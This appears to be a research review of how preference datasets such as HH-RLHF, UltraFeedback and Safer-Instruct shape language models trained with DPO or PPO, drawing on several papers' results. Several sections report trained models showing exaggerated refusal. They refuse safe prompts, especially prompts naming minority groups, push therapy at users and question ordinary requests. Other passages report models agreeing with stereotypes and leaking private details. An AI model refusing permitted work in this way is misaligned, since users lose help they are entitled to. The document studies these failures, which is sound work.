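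A model that already scores near the maximum can lose much more than it can gain. The small losses on SHP-2 are therefore better evidence about the data than the small gains on other datasets. Training on the votes of Chatbot Arena users reduced safety the most.

The effects were also small because the training questions differed from the test questions. Few people on Reddit post word problems like those in GSM8K. PRM800K, which consists of maths problems, improved reasoning more than any web dataset did, with only 6,949 pairs. StackExchange had 72 times as many pairs and lowered the reasoning score by a point. Scores on MMLU, which tests facts a model mostly picks up in pretraining, hardly changed with any of the datasets.

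Volume is the third reason, and StackExchange is the clearest case. Ivison and colleagues trained on it twice, once with 500,000 pairs and once with a random 60,908, to match the size of UltraFeedback:

| StackExchange pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| 60,908 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 56.2 | 92.0 | 56.7 |
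| 500,000 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 57.8 |

Truthfulness barely changed with the smaller set. The larger set, with more of the same data, raised it by 10.8 points but also doubled the damage to coding.

A larger dataset also means more training. The model card of the Allen Institute for AI's *tulu-v2.5-dpo-13b-shp2*, the copy trained on SHP-2, lists batches of 32 pairs and three passes through the data. At those settings, 500,000 pairs give about 47,000 updates of the model, and 60,908 pairs give about 5,700. Nobody trained the model on the small set for 47,000 updates, so it is unclear whether it needed more distinct pairs or only more updates.

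More preference data doesn't always help. Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked answers from several models, raised truthfulness to 68.2 with 180,099 pairs and to 68.1 with 60,908. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the same human-labelled pairs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the scores were 6.82, 6.90, 6.54 and 6.72, compared with 6.75 before training. Differences this small may well be noise, but the scores don't rise steadily with more data.

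### Why separate ratings did better

The two UltraFeedback rows use the same prompts and pool of answers. In one version, the label follows a single overall rating from GPT-4. In the other, GPT-4 rated each answer separately for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average was labeled as preferred. Separate ratings raised the model's overall average score from 60.3 to 61.0. Reasoning rose 2.1 points, truthfulness and instruction following each rose 1.7, and coding fell 0.6.

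Averaging probably helps because it cancels some of the errors in individual ratings. Suppose each rating equals the answer's true quality plus an error with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two ratings have correlation $\rho$. The average of four ratings then has error variance

$$\frac{s^2\,(1 + 3\rho)}{4}.$$

If the errors in the four ratings are independent, averaging them cuts the error variance to a quarter of that of a single rating. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible when the same model gives all four ratings, the variance still falls to about 63%. Smaller errors mean fewer pairs in which the worse answer is marked as chosen.

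Separate ratings also force the rater to consider each quality. Someone asked for one overall rating may be swayed by a confident tone and never check the facts, whereas a separate rating for truthfulness makes the facts count for a quarter of the total. If two answers get the same overall rating, DPO's label for them is arbitrary, but separate ratings can break the tie because the answers may still differ in one of the four.

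HelpSteer fits this explanation. Its annotators also rated several qualities separately, and training on its 9,270 pairs brought the average to 58.0, level with the 158,530 pairs of HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers gave one verdict per pair. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, so the UltraFeedback comparison is better evidence. Because that comparison rests on a 0.7-point difference between two single runs, the benefit is plausible but not certain.

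AI-labelled datasets didn't always do better than human-labelled ones. Capybara and Orca Pairs, two smaller AI-labelled datasets, each gave an average score of 57.2, lower than HelpSteer, which uses human ratings. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judges AlpacaEval, so some of UltraFeedback's gain in instruction following may come from the model learning GPT-4's preferences, though that can't explain the gains in reasoning.

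Devanathan and colleagues compared human and GPT-4 labels on the same pairs of answers. After DPO, Zephyr scored 6.99 on MT-Bench with GPT-4's labels and 6.72 with human labels. Three people who didn't know which model was which also preferred the model trained on GPT-4's labels, by 63 wins to 46 with 51 ties. But tuning $\beta$ for the human labels raised the human-label score from 6.72 to 7.18. The researchers didn't tune it for GPT-4's labels, so the original ranking may reflect how well the default $\beta$ suited each set of labels.

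### PPO and DPO on the same data

Unlike DPO, PPO trains the language model on new answers of its own, scored by a reward model. To find out how much this matters, Ivison and colleagues used both methods on five datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. These are the results for four of them:

| Dataset | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
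|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback, separate ratings | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, by a mean of 0.7 points. Changing the dataset made a bigger difference. With DPO and the same number of pairs, the model trained on UltraFeedback scored 4.3 points higher than the one trained on StackExchange. Lambert, one of the paper's authors, writes in *RLHF roundup*, an issue of his newsletter Interconnects, that variants of the algorithm normally differ less than popular datasets do.

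The overall averages are again close, but the scores in individual categories differ more. Averaged over the five datasets, PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. It was also 2.3 points better on safety, but nearly all of that gain came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena.

DPO on StackExchange lowered the model's coding score from 45.1 to 42.4, while PPO on the same pairs raised it to 46.4. The forum data alone therefore can't explain the drop, since training with a reward model built from it didn't hurt coding and may have helped. One possible reason is that DPO raises the relative probability of answers written by forum members, in a style far from the model's own, while PPO only reinforces answers that the model already writes.

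PPO takes much longer than DPO. Training on UltraFeedback took three days with PPO, plus roughly ten hours for the reward model, and nine hours with DPO. PPO's results also depend on when training stops. In a longer run with a larger reward model, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising through three passes over the prompts. The GSM8K score peaked after one pass and the IFEval score after half a pass, so a developer who tracked only AlpacaEval 2 would have trained too long for the other two benchmarks.

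### Newer models and five other datasets

In November 2025, Djuhera and colleagues published a similar comparison on newer models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B the same SFT, then trained each with DPO on five open datasets with fixed settings. TuluDPO is a large general mixture that includes UltraFeedback, and ORPO is a smaller mixture of highly rated pairs. HelpSteer here means its second version, and Code-Preference-Pairs matches working programs with copies into which its creators had inserted bugs. The averages cover 14 benchmarks, including MATH:

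| Trained on | Pairs | Llama average | Qwen average | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (after SFT) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 | 12.1 | 36.2 |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 22.7 | 43.1 |
| ORPO | 44,218 | 52.1 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 41.9 |
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| HelpSteer | about 10,700 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 14.9 | 37.7 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | about 55,000 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 15.1 | 36.3 |

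The general pattern is the same as in 2024. Every dataset raised the average, by between 0.1 and 3.9 points, and UltraFeedback again did better than HelpSteer. HelpSteer's small effect has at least two possible causes. The two answers in each pair are often about equally good, which leaves little contrast, and one pass through the dataset in batches of 128 gives the model only about 83 updates, compared with more than 2,100 for TuluDPO.

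Gains and losses on individual tests again cancelled out in the average, and they were larger this time. Code-Preference-Pairs moved Llama's average by less than 0.1, but the score on HumanEval, the original version of the coding test, rose from 57.9 to 70.7, and the score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1. Llama's TruthfulQA score rose by 9.3 points, although the dataset contains only code. Qwen's rose by only 0.5 points with the same data. A higher TruthfulQA score after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the preference data taught a model anything about truth, and this applies to the gains from SHP-2 and StackExchange too. Some of UltraFeedback's prompts came from TruthfulQA itself, so a developer has to remove them before the TruthfulQA score is of much use.

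The maths results support the point about matching questions. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts by topic. Based on its percentages, TuluDPO contains roughly 46,000 maths pairs, ORPO 13,000, UltraFeedback 2,000 and HelpSteer 350. The gains on MATH follow the same order in both models, and ORPO produced larger gains than UltraFeedback despite being smaller overall. Reasoning outside maths improved much less. On MuSR, a deduction test based on short stories, four of the five datasets lowered each model's score, usually by about a point.

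This later work does not test the 2024 findings about forum votes and safety, because none of its five datasets consists of forum comparisons and none of its 14 benchmarks measures safety. Djuhera and colleagues, too, report single scores without error bars.

They also tested which pairs cause the trouble. A reward model had disagreed with 20 to 30% of the labels in four of the datasets, and they removed those pairs and trained again. All five filtered datasets gave better averages than the originals in both models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Discarding up to a third of the data therefore worked better than keeping it all. The reward model isn't fully independent, since UltraFeedback was among the datasets it was trained on. But the benchmarks don't use that reward model, so the improvement isn't circular.

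On the newer HelpSteer3, keeping only the pairs with a large gap between the two answers' scores lowered the average by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Removing only the pairs with a disputed label raised it by 0.7 for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. The first version kept only pairs with clear prompts, undisputed labels and highly scored chosen answers. With its 170,000 pairs, Llama averaged 54.2, barely above the 54.0 it reached with TuluDPO. The gain was small because the strict filter had also removed useful examples, which lowered scores on coding and MATH. They put back 17,000 pairs, mainly maths and code, and then another 3,000 that ask for information or reasoning, some with less polished prompts. The average rose to 56.0 for Llama and 62.1 for Qwen, 2.1 and 2.5 points above TuluDPO, with 30% fewer pairs.

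Filtering the combined data by label alone gave 51.7 on Llama, below the result for unfiltered TuluDPO. Filtering TuluDPO by itself in the same way gave 54.9. Both runs used the same label check, so the difference must come from the data added by the other four datasets.

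## What is inside Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset

HH-RLHF hardly improved TÜLU 2's safety score, which was already close to the maximum. Better evidence of the dataset's effects comes from reading the answers in it and from using it to train models with no earlier safety training.

### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks for crowdworkers. In the helpfulness task, workers asked a model for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the harmlessness task, known as red teaming, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, such as planning a bank robbery or using toxic language, and picked the more harmful reply. In the harmlessness pairs, the reply the worker picked is therefore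 the rejected answer, and the other is the chosen answer.

The conversation continued from whichever reply the worker picked, and a typical conversation produced about four pairs. Helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while harmlessness conversations got worse. By the third or fourth pair of a harmlessness conversation, the prompt often includes harmful replies the model gave earlier.

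Anthropic didn't define "helpful" or "harmful" and let workers use their own intuitions, hoping that varied judgements would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. It selected workers for the quality of their writing and didn't filter them by label accuracy. Roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed the workforce. On a sample of about 320 pairs, workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did worse on it than on other test pairs.

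The two halves of the dataset also came from different mixes of models. For helpfulness, Anthropic collected 44,000 pairs from an early 52-billion-parameter model, 52,000 from a system in which a reward model picked the best of several candidate replies, and 22,000 from models already trained with reinforcement learning. For harmlessness, it collected 42,000 pairs from the early model, 2,000 from the system with the reward model and none from the later models. Workers in the harmlessness task therefore nearly always compared replies from the weakest model, and often neither reply was good.

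### What the "harmless" answers contain

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 chosen conversations from the harmlessness half, a random 10% of it. They accepted each worker's idea of what was harmful and looked only at how the model had responded. They sorted the conversations into three groups:

- Acceptable (11.8%): the model declines for safety reasons or explains why the request is harmful.
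- Unhelpful (44.5%): the model fails. It outputs nonsense, repeats the question, asks for more information or doesn't understand. One reply to a request for a list of perverse words was the unfilled template "<one of the words from the list>".
- Harmful (43.7%): the model answers the harmful request or insults a minority group, but the alternative was worse.

The training data contains about 42,500 harmlessness pairs. If the sample is representative, only about 5,000 of them have an acceptable chosen answer, which is about 3% of the 160,800 pairs in the whole training set.

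Some workers asked about violent crimes, and others asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record how serious a request was, so training gives serious and frivolous requests the same weight.

Chehbouni and colleagues labelled each conversation only once, so individual labels may be wrong. They labelled 400 conversations again and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50, which corresponds to matching labels for roughly 70% of the conversations. The overall share of each label hardly changed, so the totals are more reliable than any single label. One disputed reply mildly criticised the Black Lives Matter movement, which one annotator considered harmful and another acceptable.

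Such disagreement is common when people judge harm. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two human feedback datasets, which changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

### Why a relative label hides the problem

A relative label is correct whenever the chosen answer is the less harmful of the two, even if that answer is also harmful. In one pair that Chehbouni and colleagues reproduce, a user posing as a detective wants to frame somebody for murder and suggests a homeless man. The rejected answer proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The chosen answer asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick instead. The worker labelled this pair correctly, so checking the dataset for label noise wouldn't catch it.

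Judging each answer separately exposes such pairs. BeaverTails annotators first marked every answer as safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers in each pair. About 45% of the preferred answers are harmful, about the same share as in HH-RLHF's harmlessness half, but with these labels a developer can find and remove them.

SFT on the chosen answers trains the model to imitate all three groups. In the harmlessness half, almost nine in ten chosen answers are either failures or harmful. When a confused reply is preferred to a harmful one, DPO makes the confused reply more likely relative to the harmful one, which reduces harm without teaching the model to recognise a dangerous request. Chehbouni and colleagues found that both answers were often harmful and meant nearly the same thing. The model can learn almost nothing about safety from comparing such answers.

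Few pairs have the contrast a developer would want, with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged the safety of both answers in 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs and found this contrast in only 8.0%. Rejected answers are often just less helpful than the chosen ones, and the model judged 87.2% of them safe. It judged 6.6% of the chosen answers unsafe, compared with 43.7% in the manual audit. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 49,388 pairs probably include many about topics like cooking or history, where neither answer is dangerous.

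### Training models on the data

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small models on the dataset: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They picked older models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute any refusals to HH-RLHF. Each model went through one pass of SFT on the chosen answers and two passes of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. They did this for each of three versions of the data: the 118,263 helpfulness pairs alone, all 160,800 pairs, and a filtered set of 154,076 pairs. The filtered set left out every pair whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

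They tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and generated 25 responses to each prompt. These are the refusal rates in percent:

| Model | Safe prompts: helpful only | Safe: full | Safe: filtered | Unsafe prompts: helpful only | Unsafe: full | Unsafe: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.10 | 33.74 | 23.18 | 0.08 | 61.24 | 49.18 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.08 | 16.00 | 17.17 | 1.40 | 44.24 | 39.34 |
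| OPT 2.7B | 0.13 | 25.95 | 21.41 | 0.98 | 62.54 | 59.30 |

With the helpfulness pairs alone, GPT-2 large refused in 4 of its 5,000 responses to unsafe prompts. With the full dataset, its refusal rate rose to 61.24% on unsafe prompts and from 0.10% to 33.74% on safe ones. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones is called exaggerated refusal, or exaggerated safety.

These models had far more room to improve than TÜLU 2, which partly explains the larger effect. Their small size may also have made exaggerated refusal worse. Bai and colleagues, whose largest models had 52 billion parameters, found that larger reward models were better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. The refusal of a third of safe prompts is therefore a poor guide to how a modern model trained on the same data would behave. The three models also went through both SFT and DPO, so these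 rates don't show how much each stage contributed.

### What the refusal rate counts

The refusal rates come from a program that searches responses for set phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I am a computer program". It counts "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as a refusal, but it also counts "I'm sorry, I don't understand".

The models often failed to answer. Asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full data apologised for not understanding and asked the user to rephrase. GPT-2 replied that it didn't understand a question about the plot of the Terminator films. It gave a similar reply when asked about the process for "liquidating a group of people", where failing to answer happens to be the safe outcome. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full data and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness pairs alone.

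Part of the measured safety gain therefore comes from the model learning to imitate failed answers. The audit gives no breakdown, but among the chosen answers in the harmlessness half, failures outnumber acceptable answers by almost four to one. If a model copied the two kinds in proportion, only about one in five of its responses that didn't engage with the request would be a real refusal. This is only a rough guide, because DPO doesn't preserve such proportions.

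GPT-2 refused unsafe prompts 27.5 points more often than safe ones, even though XSTest's safe prompts deliberately resemble unsafe ones. If it had learned to act confused at random, it would have refused both equally often, so the gap is evidence that the models learned something more specific. But GPT-2 may have learned to respond to dangerous-sounding prompts by acting confused and inviting the user to rephrase, which won't prevent harm for long if the user does so.

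Chehbouni and colleagues also tested toxicity by giving the models sentences from the web that tend to draw out toxic text and running a classifier over 25 continuations of each. When the training data included the harmlessness half, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 54% to 16% for GPT-2, and from 65% to 44% and 60% to 49% for the other two models. This test doesn't rely on set phrases, so the models did become less toxic. However, replies such as "I don't understand" also get low toxicity scores, so they may account for some of the drop.

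Phrase matching can also miss refusals. GPT-2 trained on the filtered data answered the question about liquidating people by calling the situation very serious and urging the user to resolve it amicably. That response declines to help but contains neither of the phrases quoted above. People or a capable language model would avoid both errors by sorting responses into refusals, failures and answers.

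### Refusals that depend on who the prompt mentions

Exaggerated refusal didn't affect all groups equally. Chehbouni and colleagues took 25 of XSTest's safe prompts about demographic groups and inserted each of the 50 identity terms in turn, keeping the rest of the prompt the same so that any difference in refusals comes from the term. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of prompts mentioning African Americans and 88% of those mentioning Hispanic people, but 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

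The likely cause is where these words appear in the dataset. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness half, where workers often typed slurs and stereotypes to provoke the model. "Old", "young" and "American" are more common in the helpfulness half, where they appear in ordinary requests. The chosen answer to a prompt that names a minority is therefore unusually likely to be a refusal or a failure, and a small model can learn to react to the minority's name without learning to recognise an insult.

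The researchers used the filtered data to test this explanation. Removing about 6,700 pairs, 4% of the total, lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost all the identity terms. On XSTest as a whole, GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell by 10.6 points, but its refusals of unsafe prompts fell by 12.1. Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts than before. The filter also removed the examples of how to respond to real bigotry, and the researchers say they never meant the filtered data to be an improved version of the dataset.

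### What the labels were for

Bai and colleagues chose relative labels deliberately, because they wanted to test training techniques. They say explicitly that they weren't trying to define or prescribe what counts as harmful. Unlike the audit, they trained a reward model on the pairs and then used reinforcement learning, without an SFT stage on the chosen answers. A reward model can learn a lot from a pair of bad answers, because it only has to rank them.

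Reinforcement learning still produced overcautious models. Bai and colleagues report that many of their earlier models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attribute this to the way they collected the data. A flat "I can't answer that" was enough for a high harmlessness score, and workers who always picked the more harmful reply never steered a conversation towards a better one. The data showed the models what to avoid but rarely included examples of what the researchers call a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains the harm and tries to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training. They advised others to have workers pick the better reply instead.

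Researchers who later used the dataset often left out this explanation. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite Bai and colleagues. Half of them mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and they tend to present it as a consequence of making models safe rather than as a possible result of poor data. Bai and colleagues expect some of the tension to be real, since a request for help with a crime forces a choice between the two, but that conflict doesn't explain refusals to discuss contracts or film plots.

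The preferences in the helpfulness and harmlessness halves conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one half did much worse than chance on the other. This may explain why *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that refusal hardly separates chosen from rejected answers in HH-RLHF overall. If refusals tend to lose in the helpfulness half and win in the harmlessness half, the two effects would largely cancel out when the halves are combined.

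Anthropic soon switched to a method that used no human labels for harm. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), it trained its starting models only on human feedback about helpfulness. The paper reports that crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant, which was less evasive, to assistants trained on the earlier human feedback.

### Labels that contradict each other

HH-RLHF also contains wrong labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that the predictions of a reward model trained on the dataset differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method for finding wrong labels by comparing each pair with similar pairs.

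For every training pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They showed a language model one of these neighbours with its label and measured how much this changed the probability the model gave to the original pair's label. An extreme average change in either direction suggests the label is inconsistent with its neighbours' labels. They flagged the 8,500 most extreme pairs, matched each with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether either label was objectively wrong.

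Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the cases. The flagged pair was at fault in 32.4% of them, compared with 14.9% for pairs picked at random. In one example from the test set, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving home. The chosen answer suggests trying to drive as a test, and the rejected one recommends a bus or a taxi. In the neighbouring pair, the chosen answer correctly refuses to help someone cheat their way out of a drunk-driving charge.

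Song and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full dataset with DPO. The trained model favoured the answer labelled as chosen in only 41% of the pairs with confirmed errors, compared with 71% of the clean pairs. Correctly labelled pairs with similar prompts had apparently outweighed the wrong labels, so more often than not the model preferred the answer labelled as rejected.

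Correcting some of the errors raised the model's agreement with the test labels only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%. The researchers reversed 2,890 labels, deleted another 974 pairs and trained the model again, with one run on each dataset. They changed or removed about 2% of the pairs, far fewer than the random sample suggests are wrong, so a more thorough correction might help more. Some test labels are also wrong, and agreement with them doesn't measure safety directly.

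The confirmed errors also depend on Gemini's judgement. When Song and colleagues asked two other language models to review flagged pairs from the test portion, all three models gave the same verdict on only 48%. The models were instructed not to report a contradiction when both answers were poor, so a pair keeps its label even if a confused reply was preferred to a harmful one, or a harmful reply to a worse one.

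## Safety before and after each training stage

Chehbouni and colleagues tested their models only after both SFT and DPO were complete, so we can't tell from their results which stage taught the models to refuse. The distinction matters to developers because bad chosen answers need a different remedy from pairs with too little contrast. To separate the effects of the two stages, the same model has to be tested at least before training, after SFT and after DPO.

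### Five measures, stage by stage

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, ran such tests on Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They gave each model SFT on the chosen answers from about 100,000 HH-RLHF examples. From there they trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO. Before training and after each stage they measured five things:

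- Toxicity: how toxic the model's continuations are when a sentence tends to draw out toxic text.
- Stereotypes: how often the model agrees with 1,152 prejudiced statements about demographic groups.
- Ethics: how many of 983 morally wrong actions, such as peeking at another student's exam, the model fails to call wrong.
- Truthfulness: how often it picks the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question from four or five options.
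- Privacy: how often it reveals a detail such as a phone number after the user has said that the detail is private.

| Measure | Net change | Stage responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Negligible | Slight rise with SFT, slight fall with DPO |
| Agreement with stereotypes | From under 0.4 to over 0.8 | Mostly SFT |
| Moral wrongs missed | From 56.8% to 40.3% | SFT, then DPO |
| Truthfulness | 25% lower | Mostly SFT |
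| Privacy leaks | 12% higher | Mostly DPO |

The figures for truthfulness and privacy are relative changes, averaged over DPO and PPO. For example, a relative fall of 25% would lower a score from 40% to 30%.

The models got better at recognising wrong actions but also agreed with far more stereotypes. A greater tendency to say yes could explain part of both results, because the correct answer is always yes in the ethics test, where every action is wrong, and always no in the stereotype test. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the stereotype result, that the helpfulness pairs teach models to agree with users, but they don't apply it to the ethics result. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

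Truthfulness fell in Li and colleagues' models, but Ivison and colleagues found that it rose in TÜLU 2 after DPO on HH-RLHF. They had not first run SFT on HH-RLHF's chosen answers, the stage in which Li and colleagues' models lost most of their accuracy. The models differ in other ways too, but both results are consistent with the chosen answers being poor examples to imitate.

To trace such changes back to individual examples, Li and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ counted for slightly more:

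$$I(z, z') = -\nabla_\theta L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Without $H$, the formula would only compare the directions in which the two examples push the model. $H$ has a row for every parameter, so they used an approximation, and they applied it to each stage with that stage's own loss. For SFT and truthfulness in the largest Pythia model, a small number of examples seemed to account for most of the change. They didn't remove those examples and retrain the model, so the estimates remain unconfirmed.

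### Why toxicity hardly changed

For the toxicity test, each model continued about 1,200 sentences five times. A commercial classifier scored every continuation from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged each sentence's highest score. The net change differed between models and probably fell within the margin of error. The pattern was the same with harmless sentences and with instructions to be rude.

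Li and colleagues attribute this to the two stages having opposite effects on toxicity. They ran the classifier on the training data, and 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones scored above 0.5. SFT trains the model to copy the chosen answers, including the toxic ones. DPO then pushes the model away from the rejected answers, which are toxic more often, and this roughly undoes the effect of SFT.

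The explanation fits the small rise and fall, but the part about SFT is uncertain. Training on answers of which 5.7% are toxic makes a model more toxic only if it would otherwise give toxic answers to less than 5.7% of the same prompts. The paper doesn't report that rate. Repeating SFT without the toxic chosen answers would test this part of the explanation directly.

The part about DPO raises a different question, which is why the push was so weak. A gap between 5.7% and 8.6% looks small, but DPO can amplify it. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If toxicity were the only difference between the chosen and rejected answers, the formula that Pan and colleagues derived for a fully trained model would multiply the odds of a highly toxic answer by

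$$\left(\frac{0.057/0.943}{0.086/0.914}\right)^{1/0.1} \approx 0.012,$$

a cut of more than 80-fold. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and the pairs differ in many other ways that compete for the model's limited capacity to change. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also very low for the two largest models, at $2 \times 10^{-8}$ in both stages. The steps weren't too small to have any effect, since the same training more than doubled agreement with stereotypes. But the null result on toxicity doesn't prove that the pairs contained too little information about it.

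Chehbouni and colleagues found large drops in toxicity with the same dataset, but they compared models trained on all the data with models trained only on the helpfulness pairs. Li and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones. Both results can be true if the helpfulness pairs make a model more toxic and the harmlessness pairs reverse this.

### Where DPO added nothing to SFT

Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023), in *SAFER-INSTRUCT*, also tested a model after each stage, using two datasets. They trained one copy of Alpaca, an early instruction-following version of LLaMA-7B, on 9,000 HH-RLHF pairs, half about helpfulness and half about harm. They trained another copy on 9,000 pairs of their own, with the same settings.

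To build their safety pairs, Shi and colleagues took harmful text that people had already written, such as hate speech, and used it as the rejected answer. A language model then wrote a prompt that the text could be a reply to, and GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer, often a short refusal. These made up half of the 9,000 pairs. The other half paired a good answer to an ordinary instruction with an irrelevant answer from the safety data, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

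GPT-4 judged whether the models' answers to 900 prompts were safe, with 300 prompts from each of three sources. These are the percentages of safe answers:

| Training after Alpaca | HH-RLHF prompts | BeaverTails prompts | Safer-Instruct prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 53.0 | 17.7 | 39.6 |
| SFT on HH-RLHF | 85.0 | 80.7 | 47.0 | 70.9 |
| SFT and DPO on HH-RLHF | 86.0 | 81.7 | 47.7 | 71.8 |
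| SFT on Safer-Instruct | 79.7 | 74.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| SFT and DPO on Safer-Instruct | 94.7 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 85.9 |

SFT on HH-RLHF raised the average safety score by 31.3 points. DPO on the same pairs added 0.9 points, or eight more safe answers out of 900, which could easily be due to chance. On the Safer-Instruct data, DPO added 17.1 points.

Shi and colleagues conjecture that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are too alike to give DPO a strong signal, probably because the same model wrote both. In their own dataset, people wrote the rejected answers and GPT-4 wrote the chosen ones. The comparison rules out two other explanations, because the model trained on HH-RLHF still had plenty of room to improve and the DPO settings worked well on their dataset.

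The comparison doesn't isolate similarity, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the quality of their chosen answers. GPT-4 wrote answers for Safer-Instruct and also judged the results, which may have favoured that data. But a second judge, Claude 3, produced a similar gap between the two final models, and DPO on Safer-Instruct added about 15 points even on prompts from the other two sources.

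SFT on HH-RLHF produced a large gain even though many of the chosen answers in the dataset's harmlessness half are poor. The judge rated only whether an answer was safe, and a confused reply usually is. Chehbouni and colleagues found that about 56% of the chosen answers in that half are not harmful, while Alpaca gave safe answers only 39.6% of the time. SFT moves a model towards its training answers, so even mediocre answers can improve a model that starts out worse.

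Although safety improved, Alpaca's MT-Bench score fell from 4.43 to 3.03 after both stages on HH-RLHF. With Safer-Instruct, it rose to 4.78. When asked for a travel blog post about Hawaii, the HH-RLHF model replied that it was curious why the user wanted one. Shi and colleagues attribute some of the gap to GPT-4 giving lower scores to follow-up questions and higher scores to answers like its own.

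They also replaced all of GPT-4's chosen answers with one fixed sentence of apology and refusal. The resulting model gave safe answers 95.0% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the model trained on GPT-4's answers. A high safety score therefore doesn't require well-written chosen answers, because the same refusal to every dangerous request is enough.

### Removing pairs with no safety contrast

If weak contrast limits DPO, removing low-contrast pairs should help. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs of answers. Each answer is labelled safe or unsafe, and each pair has separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer. When both answers were safe, Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful one as chosen. Otherwise they chose the safer one, even if both were unsafe.

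The experiments used two starting models. The first was Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca's instruction data. Its safety rate, the share of its answers that an evaluation model released with SafeRLHF classified as safe, was 41.6%. The second was the first model after further SFT on safe answers from SafeRLHF.

| Starting model | Pairs removed before DPO | Safety rate after DPO | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
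| SFT on Alpaca data | None | 55.4% | -4.19 |
| Further SFT on safe answers | None | 71.8% | -1.62 |
| Further SFT on safe answers | Both answers unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Further SFT on safe answers | Both unsafe or both safe | 95.8% | -2.86 |

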